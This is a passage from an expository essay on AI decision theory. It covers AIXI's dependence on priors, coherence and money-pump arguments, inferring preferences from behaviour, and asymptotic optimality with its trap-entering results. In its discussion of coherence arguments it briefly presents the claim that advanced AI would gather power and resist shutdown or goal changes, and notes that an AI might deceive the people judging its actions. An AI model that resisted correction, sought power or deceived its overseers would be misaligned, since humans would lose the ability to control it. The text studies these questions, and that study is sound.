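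Instead of choosing one universal machine, one could average over all of them. Young studies this for sequence prediction, with a prior over universal machines that the predictor updates on a set of observed sequences. The resulting predictors are the same ones that we can get from single universal machines. Averaging therefore gives a way to learn from data, but we still have to choose the initial weights, just as we had to choose the machine.

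Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. This should work well for prediction, where evidence corrects a bad prior. It offers less protection against a dogmatic prior that predicts harm only if the agent itself presses right, because that prior is compatible with any number of recordings of other people pressing right unharmed. The theorems show that an agent could have such a prior and still be Bayes-optimal, but they give no reason to think that ordinary training produces one.

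### Exploration and what the agent does learn

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. In the example where left gives a reward of 0.1, the agent would draw the harmless world about once in every hundred draws, press right, and discover the reward of 1. In the version where right is fatal, the same draw would lead it to press right and lose all future rewards.

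An agent that explores in this way is no longer Bayes-optimal, because the experiment isn't worth the risk under its dogmatic prior. The designer gets a different guarantee instead. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that its agent, which acts at random with a small fixed probability, comes close to optimal performance in the limit under certain assumptions. In the two-button world, an agent that otherwise always presses left but acts at random 2% of the time has a 1% chance of pressing right at each step until it is trapped. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this lowers its value from 0.6 to about 0.3.

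AIXI keeps one guarantee under every universal prior, including a dogmatic one. If the true environment is in its class, its estimate of the value of its own policy approaches the true value as it follows that policy:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1},$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. This is *on-policy convergence*. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, lists it alongside the dogmatic-prior theorem, and the two are compatible. The agent that presses left in the harmless world learns that left will keep paying 0.1, but it never learns that right pays 1. An agent in a trap learns, correctly, that it will earn nothing.

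On-policy convergence holds for any policy the agent follows, so it guarantees nothing about how well the agent behaves. It limits only how wrong the agent can be about the results of its own actions. The agent that gets a third of the bits right will eventually predict which of its answers are wrong and still give those answers.

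## Coherence and expected utility

Philosophers and AI researchers use coherence arguments to show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number. Some of them argue from this that advanced AI will pursue its goals single-mindedly.

### The theorem and the money pump

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between *lotteries*, each of which assigns probabilities to the same set of outcomes. The theorem has four conditions:

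1. *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both are diluted with the same chance of Z.
4. *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

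An agent satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) exactly when there is a utility function $U$ such that the agent prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ if and only if $\mathbb{E}_L[U] > \mathbb{E}_M[U]$.

To find the utilities, suppose the three possible outcomes are a reward of 1, 0.6 or 0 forever, and we assign utility 1 to the best and 0 to the worst. If the agent is indifferent between getting 0.6 forever for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, then 0.6 forever has utility 0.8. The theorem doesn't require utility to equal reward, or even to rise with it.

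*Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) classifies this result as a *representation theorem*, which starts from assumptions about preferences and proves that expected utility can represent them. If there are 100 outcomes, assigning a number to each is enough to determine the choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over them, but the theorem does not restrict which outcomes get high numbers.

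*Money-pump arguments* are meant to show that an agent will lose something by breaking one of the theorem's conditions, which the theorem itself does not establish. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. Starting with tea, it pays to swap for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and ends up with the same drink and three cents less. It has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

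Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the argument that AI researchers have built on this:

1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we can represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximising expected utility.

People who make this argument typically add that such an AI will probably gather power and resources and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

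### A utility function for every policy

The conclusion in step 3 is much weaker than it sounds if utility can depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$ and define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in history } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ takes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets the maximum utility of 1 in every environment, so it maximises expected utility whatever it believes about the world. This construction makes any policy optimal for some goal, much as buddy environments make any policy Pareto optimal.

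The agent that presses right at the first step of the two-button world gets a utility of 1 from its own $U_\pi$ and a reward value of 0. Always pressing left would have earned it a reward value of 0.6 and a utility of 0. Nobody can exploit this agent by its own standards, because it gets everything it wants. The same is true of the drinks trader. Its policy is to accept each of those swaps, so it does what its $U_\pi$ rewards every time it loses three cents.

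A robot that twitches at random needs a little more care. Suppose it tosses a coin at each of ten steps to decide which arm to move. There are 1,024 possible sequences of movements, and a utility function that rewards only one of them gives the robot an expected utility of about 0.001. But we can count the result of each toss as an observation and pay 1 if every movement matched its toss. The robot then gets 1 every time. (A function that gives every history the same utility also works, though it fits all other robots equally well.)

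One version of the construction gives a reward of 1 for each step at which the agent follows its policy, and it can fail if the agent's life can end. For example, if the policy is to switch itself off at step 10, an agent that stays on at that step and follows the policy afterwards would collect more reward than one that always follows it. Making the reward depend on the whole history removes this problem.

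Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, used this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He argues that maximising a utility function can't by itself imply having a goal, because all behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. In the terms used here, "maximises expected utility for some function of histories" is a trivial guarantee. A machine that calculated how to maximise its future twitches might well fight for electricity so that it could go on twitching. The twitching robot will not, because $U_\pi$ only describes its behaviour and plays no part in producing it.

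Shah didn't conclude that AI is safe. Shah thinks a system that stores an explicit utility function and searches for ways to maximise it would usually have goals in the ordinary sense, because a function someone can write down is probably fairly simple. There may also be good reasons to expect people to build such systems, but those reasons concern people and training methods and don't follow from the theorem.

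### What has to be added

The obvious repair is to let utility depend only on outcomes, the states the world ends up in, and not on how it got there. This excludes an assistant that wants to win a contract but refuses to lie for it, even when the lie would leave no trace, because the assistant cares about something other than the final state. The repair therefore adds the premise that advanced AI won't be like that assistant.

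Defenders of coherence arguments think training will make a system's preferences coherent. Reinforcement learning usually rewards results, so a system that trades in circles or wastes energy scores badly, and training removes the tendency. This argument is reasonable, and today's training methods give it some support. But it is about what training selects for, and it doesn't depend on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

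Restricting utility to outcomes still allows behavior that looks like a mistake. The agent that presses right may want to be in the trap. Even the drinks trader, who ends up with tea and 97 cents instead of tea and 100 cents, might like having less money. We can call the three cents a loss only if we know that the agent wants money.

| What utility may depend on | Twitches at random | Presses right first | Pays to trade in circles |
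|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only the outcome | Allowed, if it is indifferent | Allowed, if it wants the trap | Allowed, if it wants less money |
| Reward or money, more being better | Excluded | Allowed, if it expects the mirror image | Excluded |

The last row assumes that the first two agents consider only the two-button world and its mirror image. The twitching robot fails because, after pressing left and being rewarded once, it knows that pressing right will end its reward, but it eventually presses right anyway. The right-pressing agent still passes because fixing what an agent wants doesn't fix what it believes, and pressing right is a good bet under a prior that strongly favours the mirror image.

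If more resources would let an agent reach a higher utility, its best plan includes getting them. But an agent with utility function $U_\pi$ can already get the maximum by doing what it does, so it has no use for more resources. The worrying conclusion that an agent will keep seeking resources therefore holds only if extra resources keep raising the utility it can reach.

Money pumps also need somebody to operate them. In the discussion below Thornley's post, the commenter MichaelStJules asked who would exploit a superintelligence with one, since many of the trades seem contrived and unlikely to come up without an adversary. An AI that trades inconsistently might lose money in financial markets, but it could become consistent about trading and nothing else. Lauro Langosco answered that the usual prediction is only that AI will be coherent enough in practice that we can't count on its inconsistencies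 to let us shut it down.

Another possible addition is simplicity. A policy could be an arbitrary table with an entry for everything the agent might have observed. With two possible observations per step, a table for 300 steps has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical machine can store it, so real agents must have some structure. That structure needn't be a goal, though. The policy "always press right" can be described in three words, and a robot whose motor is driven by a random number generator is also very simple.

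*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Compression may be one such connection. "Win at chess", together with a general method of planning, is far shorter than a list of the right move in every position, whereas $U_\pi$ is never much shorter than $\pi$, because it has to contain $\pi$. We could reserve the word "goal" for utility functions that shorten the description. That definition is more useful, but we would have to study a trained AI to find out whether it fits.

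Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion than the one Shah attacked. An incoherent agent will, in some situations, do worse by its own standards than it could have, and this gives it a reason to change. Grace grants that these situations may never arise. The argument works best for an agent that already cares about outcomes, notices its losses and can alter itself, and it gives the twitching robot no reason to do anything.

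### Whether any theorem forces coherence

Shah objects that step 3 of the argument is too weak if utility ranges over histories. Thornley disputes step 1, on the reading where step 3 would be a substantive claim. He argues that no theorem shows that agents that can't be represented as expected-utility maximisers risk pursuing dominated strategies.

Thornley reviews the theorems that people cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies, and neither do the later representation theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. *Dutch book* arguments show that an agent can be led into a sure loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they put no limits on its preferences. The *complete class theorem* comes closest because it links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are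 complete and transitive.

Most of the dispute concerns completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Suppose an AI has no preference between giving a town a clinic and giving it a school. If the AI is indifferent, adding a dollar to the clinic's budget will make it prefer the clinic. If it still has no preference after the extra dollar, it has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete.

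A gap in the AI's preferences seems to allow a money pump. The AI starts with the clinic, swaps it for the school, and then swaps the school for the same clinic with a slightly smaller budget. It has no preference against either swap, but it ends up with something worse than it started with. Thornley's answer is that the AI should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The AI gave up the original clinic, so it refuses the one with the smaller budget and keeps the school.

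The rule never makes the AI act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead. Suppose it turns down A in order to choose later between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires the AI to choose C. This could go against the AI's preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the AI would not have turned A down.

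In the February 2023 comments on Thornley's post, Shah objected to the title because every theorem has assumptions, and proved the small result that an agent which can't be money-pumped has no cyclic preferences. Shah and Thornley eventually agreed that an agent with complete, transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximising expected utility. They still disagreed about whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake by leaving out the first condition.

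Oliver Habryka found completeness reasonable and asked for an example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Another commenter pointed to John Wentworth's earlier proposal that agents with incomplete preferences trade only when offered something they strictly prefer. That rule blocks the pump above, but Thornley notes that an agent following it would refuse to swap the clinic for the school, and so would miss a later chance to swap the school for a better clinic. Jan Kulveit went further than Thornley and called completeness "actually crazy", because comparing options takes computation and no real agent could compare them all.

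I think the most serious objection to the rule itself came from Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who had written a book defending money-pump arguments. Gustafsson holds that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the AI holds the school, it can no longer get the full clinic, so on his view having turned that clinic down shouldn't count against the poorer one now. Thornley replied that the question was how advanced AI will behave, and an AI might follow the rule whether or not rationality requires it. That reply is enough to defeat step 1 as a theorem, but it doesn't establish how likely such AIs are.

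### Whether useful AI must be dangerous

More recent discussion on the forum LessWrong has moved from theorems to how much constraints reduce an AI's performance or add to its training. One participant imagines an AI trained to trade for profit by any means, and a second AI that copies the first AI's choice when it is legal and otherwise makes no trade. The second AI also maximises a utility function, defined over situations and actions, and can be nearly as profitable, though it might take two training runs instead of one. Chess programs already play at a superhuman level while considering only legal moves.

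$U_\pi$ can describe a law-abiding agent as well as a ruinous one, and the example shows that coherence and usefulness don't logically require an AI to grab resources. But it doesn't show that the safer design will win. Judging whether an action was acceptable is often harder than measuring profit, especially if the AI might be deceiving the people who judge. Someone also has to build the first trader before anyone can copy it, and that would be dangerous if it were very capable. Companies in a race may also not want to pay for the second run.

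### Reading preferences from behaviour

The same freedom also causes trouble when an AI tries to work out what a person wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In one of the first papers on it, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) noted that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal.

People also make mistakes, so an AI has to infer how they choose as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the way of choosing a *planner*: a function $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $p(R)$. Any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ explains the policy $\pi$ perfectly. Suppose someone in the two-button world always presses left. At least five explanations fit:

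| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What an AI serving that want would press |
|---|---|---|
| The world's reward | Plans well | Left |
| Nothing at all | Presses left regardless | Either |
| To press left | Takes the best immediate action | Left |
| To avoid pressing left | Takes the worst immediate action | Right |
| As little of the world's reward as possible | Plans as badly as possible | Right |

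Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows the person's whole policy. They also apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the AI then does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

One might expect Occam's razor to pick out the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of an explanation by its shortest program, as AIXI's prior does for environments, and prove that it doesn't. From any correct explanation $(p, R)$, a program can compute the policy $\pi = p(R)$. A few more instructions turn $\pi$ into any of the three explanations in the middle of the table, so each of them satisfies

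$$K(\text{middle explanation}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for a small constant $c$. This holds for the simplest explanation too, so the middle ones are always close to the simplest. The last explanation is the first with both signs reversed, and reversing signs takes only a few instructions. Simplicity therefore can't tell a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

The proof requires a programming language in which these operations are short. As with the choice of machine for AIXI, someone could design a language that gives the true explanation the shortest code, but they would already have to know that explanation.

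Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. In experiments on anchoring, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful account of human irrationality must include such details, whereas "presses left regardless" only has to describe the behaviour. They argue for this conjecture without proving it, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

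Many methods get around the problem by assuming that people are *noisily rational*, which means that the better an action is, the more likely they are to take it. This rules out the person who always chooses the worst action, but it makes the methods treat systematic mistakes as preferences. If someone keeps missing deadlines through bad planning, the method may infer that they like missing them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share some such assumptions, but an AI can't derive them from behaviour alone.

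## Optimality in the limit

An agent can be Pareto optimal, Bayes optimal or coherent and still do badly in the environment it actually faces. An *asymptotically optimal* agent will eventually do about as well as anyone who knew the environment could do from the same position, whichever environment in the class it faces.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version. Let $V_\nu^*(h_t)$ be the highest value that any policy could still get in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_t$. A policy $\pi$ is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in the class $\mathcal{M}$ if, for every $\nu \in \mathcal{M}$,

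$$V_\nu^*(h_t) - V_\nu^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Write $\Delta_t$ for the gap on the left. The policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if only the average gap has to vanish:

$$\frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \cdots + \Delta_t}{t} \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of steps they take up goes to 0. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with two levers, one that pays 1 and one that pays 0, which pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its mistakes keep getting rarer, with only 20 in the first million steps, so its average gap goes to 0. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ the gap is at least 0.01 at each of those steps, so the agent isn't strongly optimal.

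### Which agents have the property

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, refuting a conjecture of Hutter's. AIXI fails because it eventually stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a small example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the second button straight away is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from the first. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the button will never give a reward. Trying it again at any later step is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never does, even if the button starts giving 1 at step 1,000.

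Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments if the discounting is computable. In a world where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long unbroken runs of "down", since each run would pull its value well below 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a run of 29 steps is long enough, because those steps carry about a quarter of the discount weight. Let $T$ be a step after which the policy never makes such a run. A second world is identical until $T$, but after $T$ a run of 29 "downs" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never makes that run, so it gets at most 0.5 while at least about 0.75 is available, and the gap never falls below about 0.25.

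They also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because for each one, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy takes. They did construct a weakly optimal agent, but it is uncomputable. It usually acts as if it were in the first environment on its list that fits the evidence, and it explores at random in bursts that get rarer but longer.

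Later agents cover environments with randomness. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn enough from it. Thompson sampling is optimal *in mean*, which means the expected gap goes to 0. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) finally achieved the strong version with an agent called Inq. In the table, "horizon" means the number of steps ahead that carry nearly all the discount weight.

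| Agent | What its designers or later authors proved | Condition on discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's explorer | Weak, in deterministic computable environments | Geometric |
| BayesExp | Weak, in all computable environments | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | Optimal in mean, but not strongly optimal | None |
| Inq | Strong, in all computable environments | Horizon stays bounded |

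(Inq's designers list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal as well, but Leike and colleagues left that question open.)

Inq doesn't contradict the 2011 result because it chooses some of its actions at random. Value is an average over the agent's random choices, so a small chance of starting an experiment that sacrifices reward lowers it only slightly. That chance can shrink toward zero while the experiments continue forever. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores about 14 times in the first million steps and about 21 times in the first billion, and the count grows without limit. The 2011 proof relies on a fixed step $T$ after which the long runs are over, and a random policy may have no such step.

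Thompson sampling follows each sampled policy for many steps, so after the first bad press in a long experiment, it is certain to make the next one. Leike and colleagues construct a world in which this lowers its value by at least 0.005 infinitely often, with $\gamma = 0.99$. At each step, Inq continues an experiment with a probability that depends on the expected information gain. Even in the middle of a long experiment, it is likely to return to its best-known plan, so its value stays high.

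### A billion bad steps

A limit doesn't depend on any finite number of initial steps. So if we take an agent that satisfies the guarantee and add a billion terrible steps at the start, the resulting agent also satisfies it.

Let $\pi$ be strongly optimal, and let $\pi'$ be a policy that follows any rule we like for a billion steps. It then erases its memory and runs $\pi$ as though the next step were the first. Write $g$ for the history of the first billion steps, $h$ for what happens afterwards, and $\nu_g$ for the environment that begins where $g$ ended. Then

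$$V_\nu^*(gh) - V_\nu^{\pi'}(gh) = V_{\nu_g}^*(h) - V_{\nu_g}^{\pi}(h).$$

The right side goes to 0 because $\pi$ is strongly optimal, so the left side does too. The weak version also still holds, because the bad steps add at most a billion to the sum, and so at most 0.001 to the average after a trillion steps.

The proof requires $\nu_g$ to belong to the class, so the class must be closed under conditioning on a history. The class of all computable environments is closed in this way, because a program can store $g$ and continue from there. A smaller class may not be. Suppose it contains only a world in which left pays on odd steps and right pays on even ones, so that alternating, starting with left, is optimal. An agent that starts this policy after a billion and one bad steps will press the wrong button forever.

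The relative weights of upcoming steps also have to be the same from the later starting point, as they are under geometric discounting. Under other discount schedules, $\pi$ has to be optimal for the schedule that remains after the first billion steps. We can build Inq for that schedule whenever the horizon is bounded.

Erasing the memory matters because the guarantee covers only histories that $\pi$ itself produces. A *self-optimising* policy must meet the stronger requirement of approaching the best value on histories that another policy produced. Kim and Lee prove that their own agent can fail this requirement, because it learns how good each action is if the other policy makes the later choices.

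Suppose left always pays 0.6, right always pays 0, and the agent can switch whenever it likes. If $\pi'$ presses right for a billion steps, its value at the start is below $0.99^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, which has more than four million zeros after the decimal point. Yet $\pi'$ is still strongly asymptotically optimal. Nearly all the discount weight falls on early steps, to which the guarantee does not apply. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this tension between discounting, which gives the present the most weight, and a guarantee about the distant future.

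Nobody would build $\pi'$ on purpose, but the theorems about sensible agents also don't bound how long learning takes. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the optimal value vanishes, but they give no rate and think that a concrete one is probably impossible for such a large class of environments. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out that a sensible agent will need a billion steps to get close to optimal.

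### One step into a trap

In the two-button world, an agent can lose everything with a single press and still satisfy the guarantee exactly. Suppose it presses right at the first step, which puts it in the trap, and then runs Inq from scratch. Its gap is 0.6 at the first step and 0 at every later step, because the comparator is then in the trap too.

Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out when they introduced the definitions. They called such a trap "hell" and thought the problem was unavoidable for an agent learning in a world that contains one. Leike and Hutter likewise note that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into a trap where the best policy is simple.

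A comparator that starts at the first step would catch this agent. After $m$ steps in the two-button world, always pressing left has earned $0.6m$ and the right-pressing agent nothing, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Leike and colleagues show when asymptotic optimality is enough to prevent that. They call an environment *recoverable* if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[V^*(h_t)] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^*(h_t)]\right| \to 0,$$

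where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for that environment. The formula compares behaving as badly as possible until step $t$ with having behaved optimally all along, and requires the difference in what the agent can still achieve to vanish. In a recoverable environment, with suitable discounting, any agent that is optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than time.

The two-button world isn't recoverable, since the difference stays at 0.6. The assumption is also stronger than it looks when $\gamma$ is fixed, because the horizon then never grows. Recovery must therefore lose the agent less and less reward over the same number of steps, which rules out many worlds in which the agent can always find its way back. Even in a recoverable world, the agent with a billion bad steps still satisfies the guarantee. It loses at most about a billion units of reward in its bad period, so its average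 loss per step tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

### Why exploration ends in destruction

The guarantee does not forbid entering a trap. In their paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues prove the worse result that, in many environments, an agent that satisfies the guarantee is certain to enter any trap that stays within reach.

The theorem applies to any event, such as "the agent gets destroyed". An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps coming up in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability above some $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise, the event has *become inaccessible*. The theorem assumes that the true environment has *no heaven*, meaning that the agent's value doesn't approach 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward again and again, but not nearly all the time. Under this assumption,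 if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The main step is a lemma that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent has tried some plan four times in such a situation and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent completes the plan a fifth time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. Since that never happens, the agent can't tell the two environments apart. In the second environment, it could get a value of 1 by trying the plan once more, but it repeatedly gets less. So it isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any finite number of tries.

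The no-heaven assumption ensures that the imagined reward is an improvement. An agent that already gets almost 1 at every step has nothing to gain from a fifth try. (BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even then.)

If an agent keeps trying everything, and each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1%. The attempts never end, so its chance of surviving falls towards zero. In the two-button world, a single attempt is enough. Every strongly optimal agent for the full class eventually presses right with probability 1, because "right has not yet been pressed" is a recognisable situation, the plan has one step, and rewards never exceed 0.6.

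Kim and Lee's agent comes within a chosen tolerance of the best value, and their theorem allows it to act at random at a rate of at most the tolerance times $(1-\gamma)/10$. With a tolerance of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is at most one step in 10,000. An agent that acted at random at this maximum rate and otherwise always pressed left would first press right after 20,000 steps on average. Its value at the start would still be about 0.597 because discounting gives so little weight to a loss that late, though the loss would matter to anyone who still depended on the agent then.

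The alternative to destruction is incapacitation, which is hardly better. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* when its own destruction becomes inaccessible. An advanced agent in the real world can come to harm in so many ways that losing all of them would mean losing most of its abilities. They compare this to a psychiatric hospital, where even a pen may be too dangerous to hand out. The term would be odd for a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself.

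The theorem also applies to events other than "destruction", such as poisoning a reservoir, if the agent keeps getting opportunities to cause them. For a weakly optimal agent, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Either the event happens, or the opportunities stop making up a positive share of the agent's time.

The proof depends on far-fetched environments, in which doing something pointless for the fifth time leads to endless reward. They resemble the buddy environments that make every policy Pareto optimal, but here they make the guarantee harder to satisfy, until an agent can do so only by ignoring the risks it takes. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly, and was bothered that the question would have to stay open. A sensible child leaves it open, and so gives up asymptotic optimality. AIXI may do the same when it stops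 exploring, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable behaviour in view of their result. (With a dogmatic prior, AIXI may give up exploring even where it is safe.)

The theorem also explains why so much of the field assumes that an agent can undo every mistake. Under that assumption, no mistake does permanent harm, so an agent can explore without limit and still do well in the end. Cohen and colleagues grant that their result justifies the assumption in one sense, since the prospects without it are so bleak. But an exploration method that is excellent in a world without traps is sure to find the traps in a world that has them. A more capable learner would not avoid this problem, as it might avoid crashing a self-driving car, because the theorem covers every agent that meets the definition. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent with a different target, called Mentee, which leaves exploration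 to a mentor and has to do at least as well as the mentor in the limit.

### Beliefs that are right in the end

A similar weakness appears in a guarantee about beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities every day. The paper treats the probabilities as market prices. If the price of a statement is 0.3, a trader can pay 0.3 for a share worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader running an efficient program can exploit the market.

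This condition has many consequences. For example, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why each price must converge. If a price swung between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, a trader could buy at 0.3, sell at 0.7 and gain 0.4 on every swing. The prices also end up consistent with one another, as probabilities should be.

But a million swings would earn the trader only 400,000, a finite amount, so the criterion allows them. *Logical Induction* proves more generally that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. So if we replace a logical inductor's first billion days of prices with nonsense, such as a price of 0.01 for "1 + 1 = 2", it will still be a logical inductor.

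The proof turns any trader that exploits one market into a trader that exploits the other. The new trader makes the same trades as the old one by using the first market's prices on the days when the two markets differ. There are finitely many of those days, so these prices can be written into its program. Its profits differ from the old trader's only on those days, and by a limited amount, so its gains are still unlimited.

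Here the reasoner has to return to exactly the prices that the original would have given, rather than start afresh after the bad period. There is no counterpart to the trap, because a wrong price for "1 + 1 = 2" doesn't change arithmetic, and the reasoner can still correct it a billion days later. The trap comes back when somebody acts on the prices. If an agent uses today's probability to decide whether to press right, accuracy in the limit doesn't help it.

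### Whether to aim for more

Michael Cohen, first author on the curiosity paper, asked in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* whether alignment researchers can hope to prove anything stronger than safety in the limit. He had recently proved, under some assumptions, that a certain agent would become "benign" with probability 1, but he would have preferred a proof that covered the agent's entire lifetime.

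The post argues that such a proof is impossible even for a very good design. Suppose an agent correctly understands what counts as evidence about what people want. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and they could, with positive probability, flip exactly the bits needed to create that sequence. So the agent isn't safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. In the long run, though, the share of flipped bits settles at a tiny value that a competent learner should handle, so the agent may still be safe asymptotically.

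The argument is correct, but it rules out only a probability of exactly 1. If a disaster requires 1,000 particular bits to flip, each with an independent chance of one in ten billion, its probability is $10^{-10{,}000}$. Cohen was willing to accept that risk, and used the example to ask what to prove instead.

One commenter replied that a "probably approximately correct" bound should be available, with a chance of failure for each step $T$ that shrinks as $T$ grows. The commenter expected such bounds for environments with simple, fully visible states, but thought asymptotic optimality was probably the best available guarantee for general ones. Leike and colleagues would prefer finite guarantees, but they also think these are likely impossible in the general setting without further assumptions.

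A bound that must hold by a stated time would exclude the agent with a billion bad steps, but not the agent that presses right if the comparator starts from that agent's current position. A guarantee that excludes both agents needs a time limit and a different comparator.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, which came up in the same discussion, makes both repairs by measuring regret from the first step and giving an explicit bound, but it requires an adviser who never enters traps. For more general environments, Kosoy suggested assuming a baseline policy that never strays too far from the best course, measured by the time it would take to get back. Another commenter objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most actions that look reasonable don't have important irreversible consequences, so the assumption, and therefore the guarantee, can hold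 approximately. This seems right for everyday decisions, but it is harder to accept for the first use of a powerful new technology, when nobody has much experience of which actions look reasonable and aren't.

Kosoy also regards vanishing *Bayesian regret* as a minimum that any reasonable learner must meet. This is the agent's shortfall from the first step, averaged over the prior, and it must disappear as the agent becomes more patient:

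$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^\pi\right) \to 0 \quad \text{as } \gamma \to 1.$$

The agent that presses right fails this test if the prior gives the two-button world any weight, because it loses 0.6 there however patient it is. If the prior gives equal weight to the two-button world and its mirror image, every agent fails, with a Bayesian regret of at least 0.3. The test therefore makes sense only for a class that an agent can learn without gambling first.

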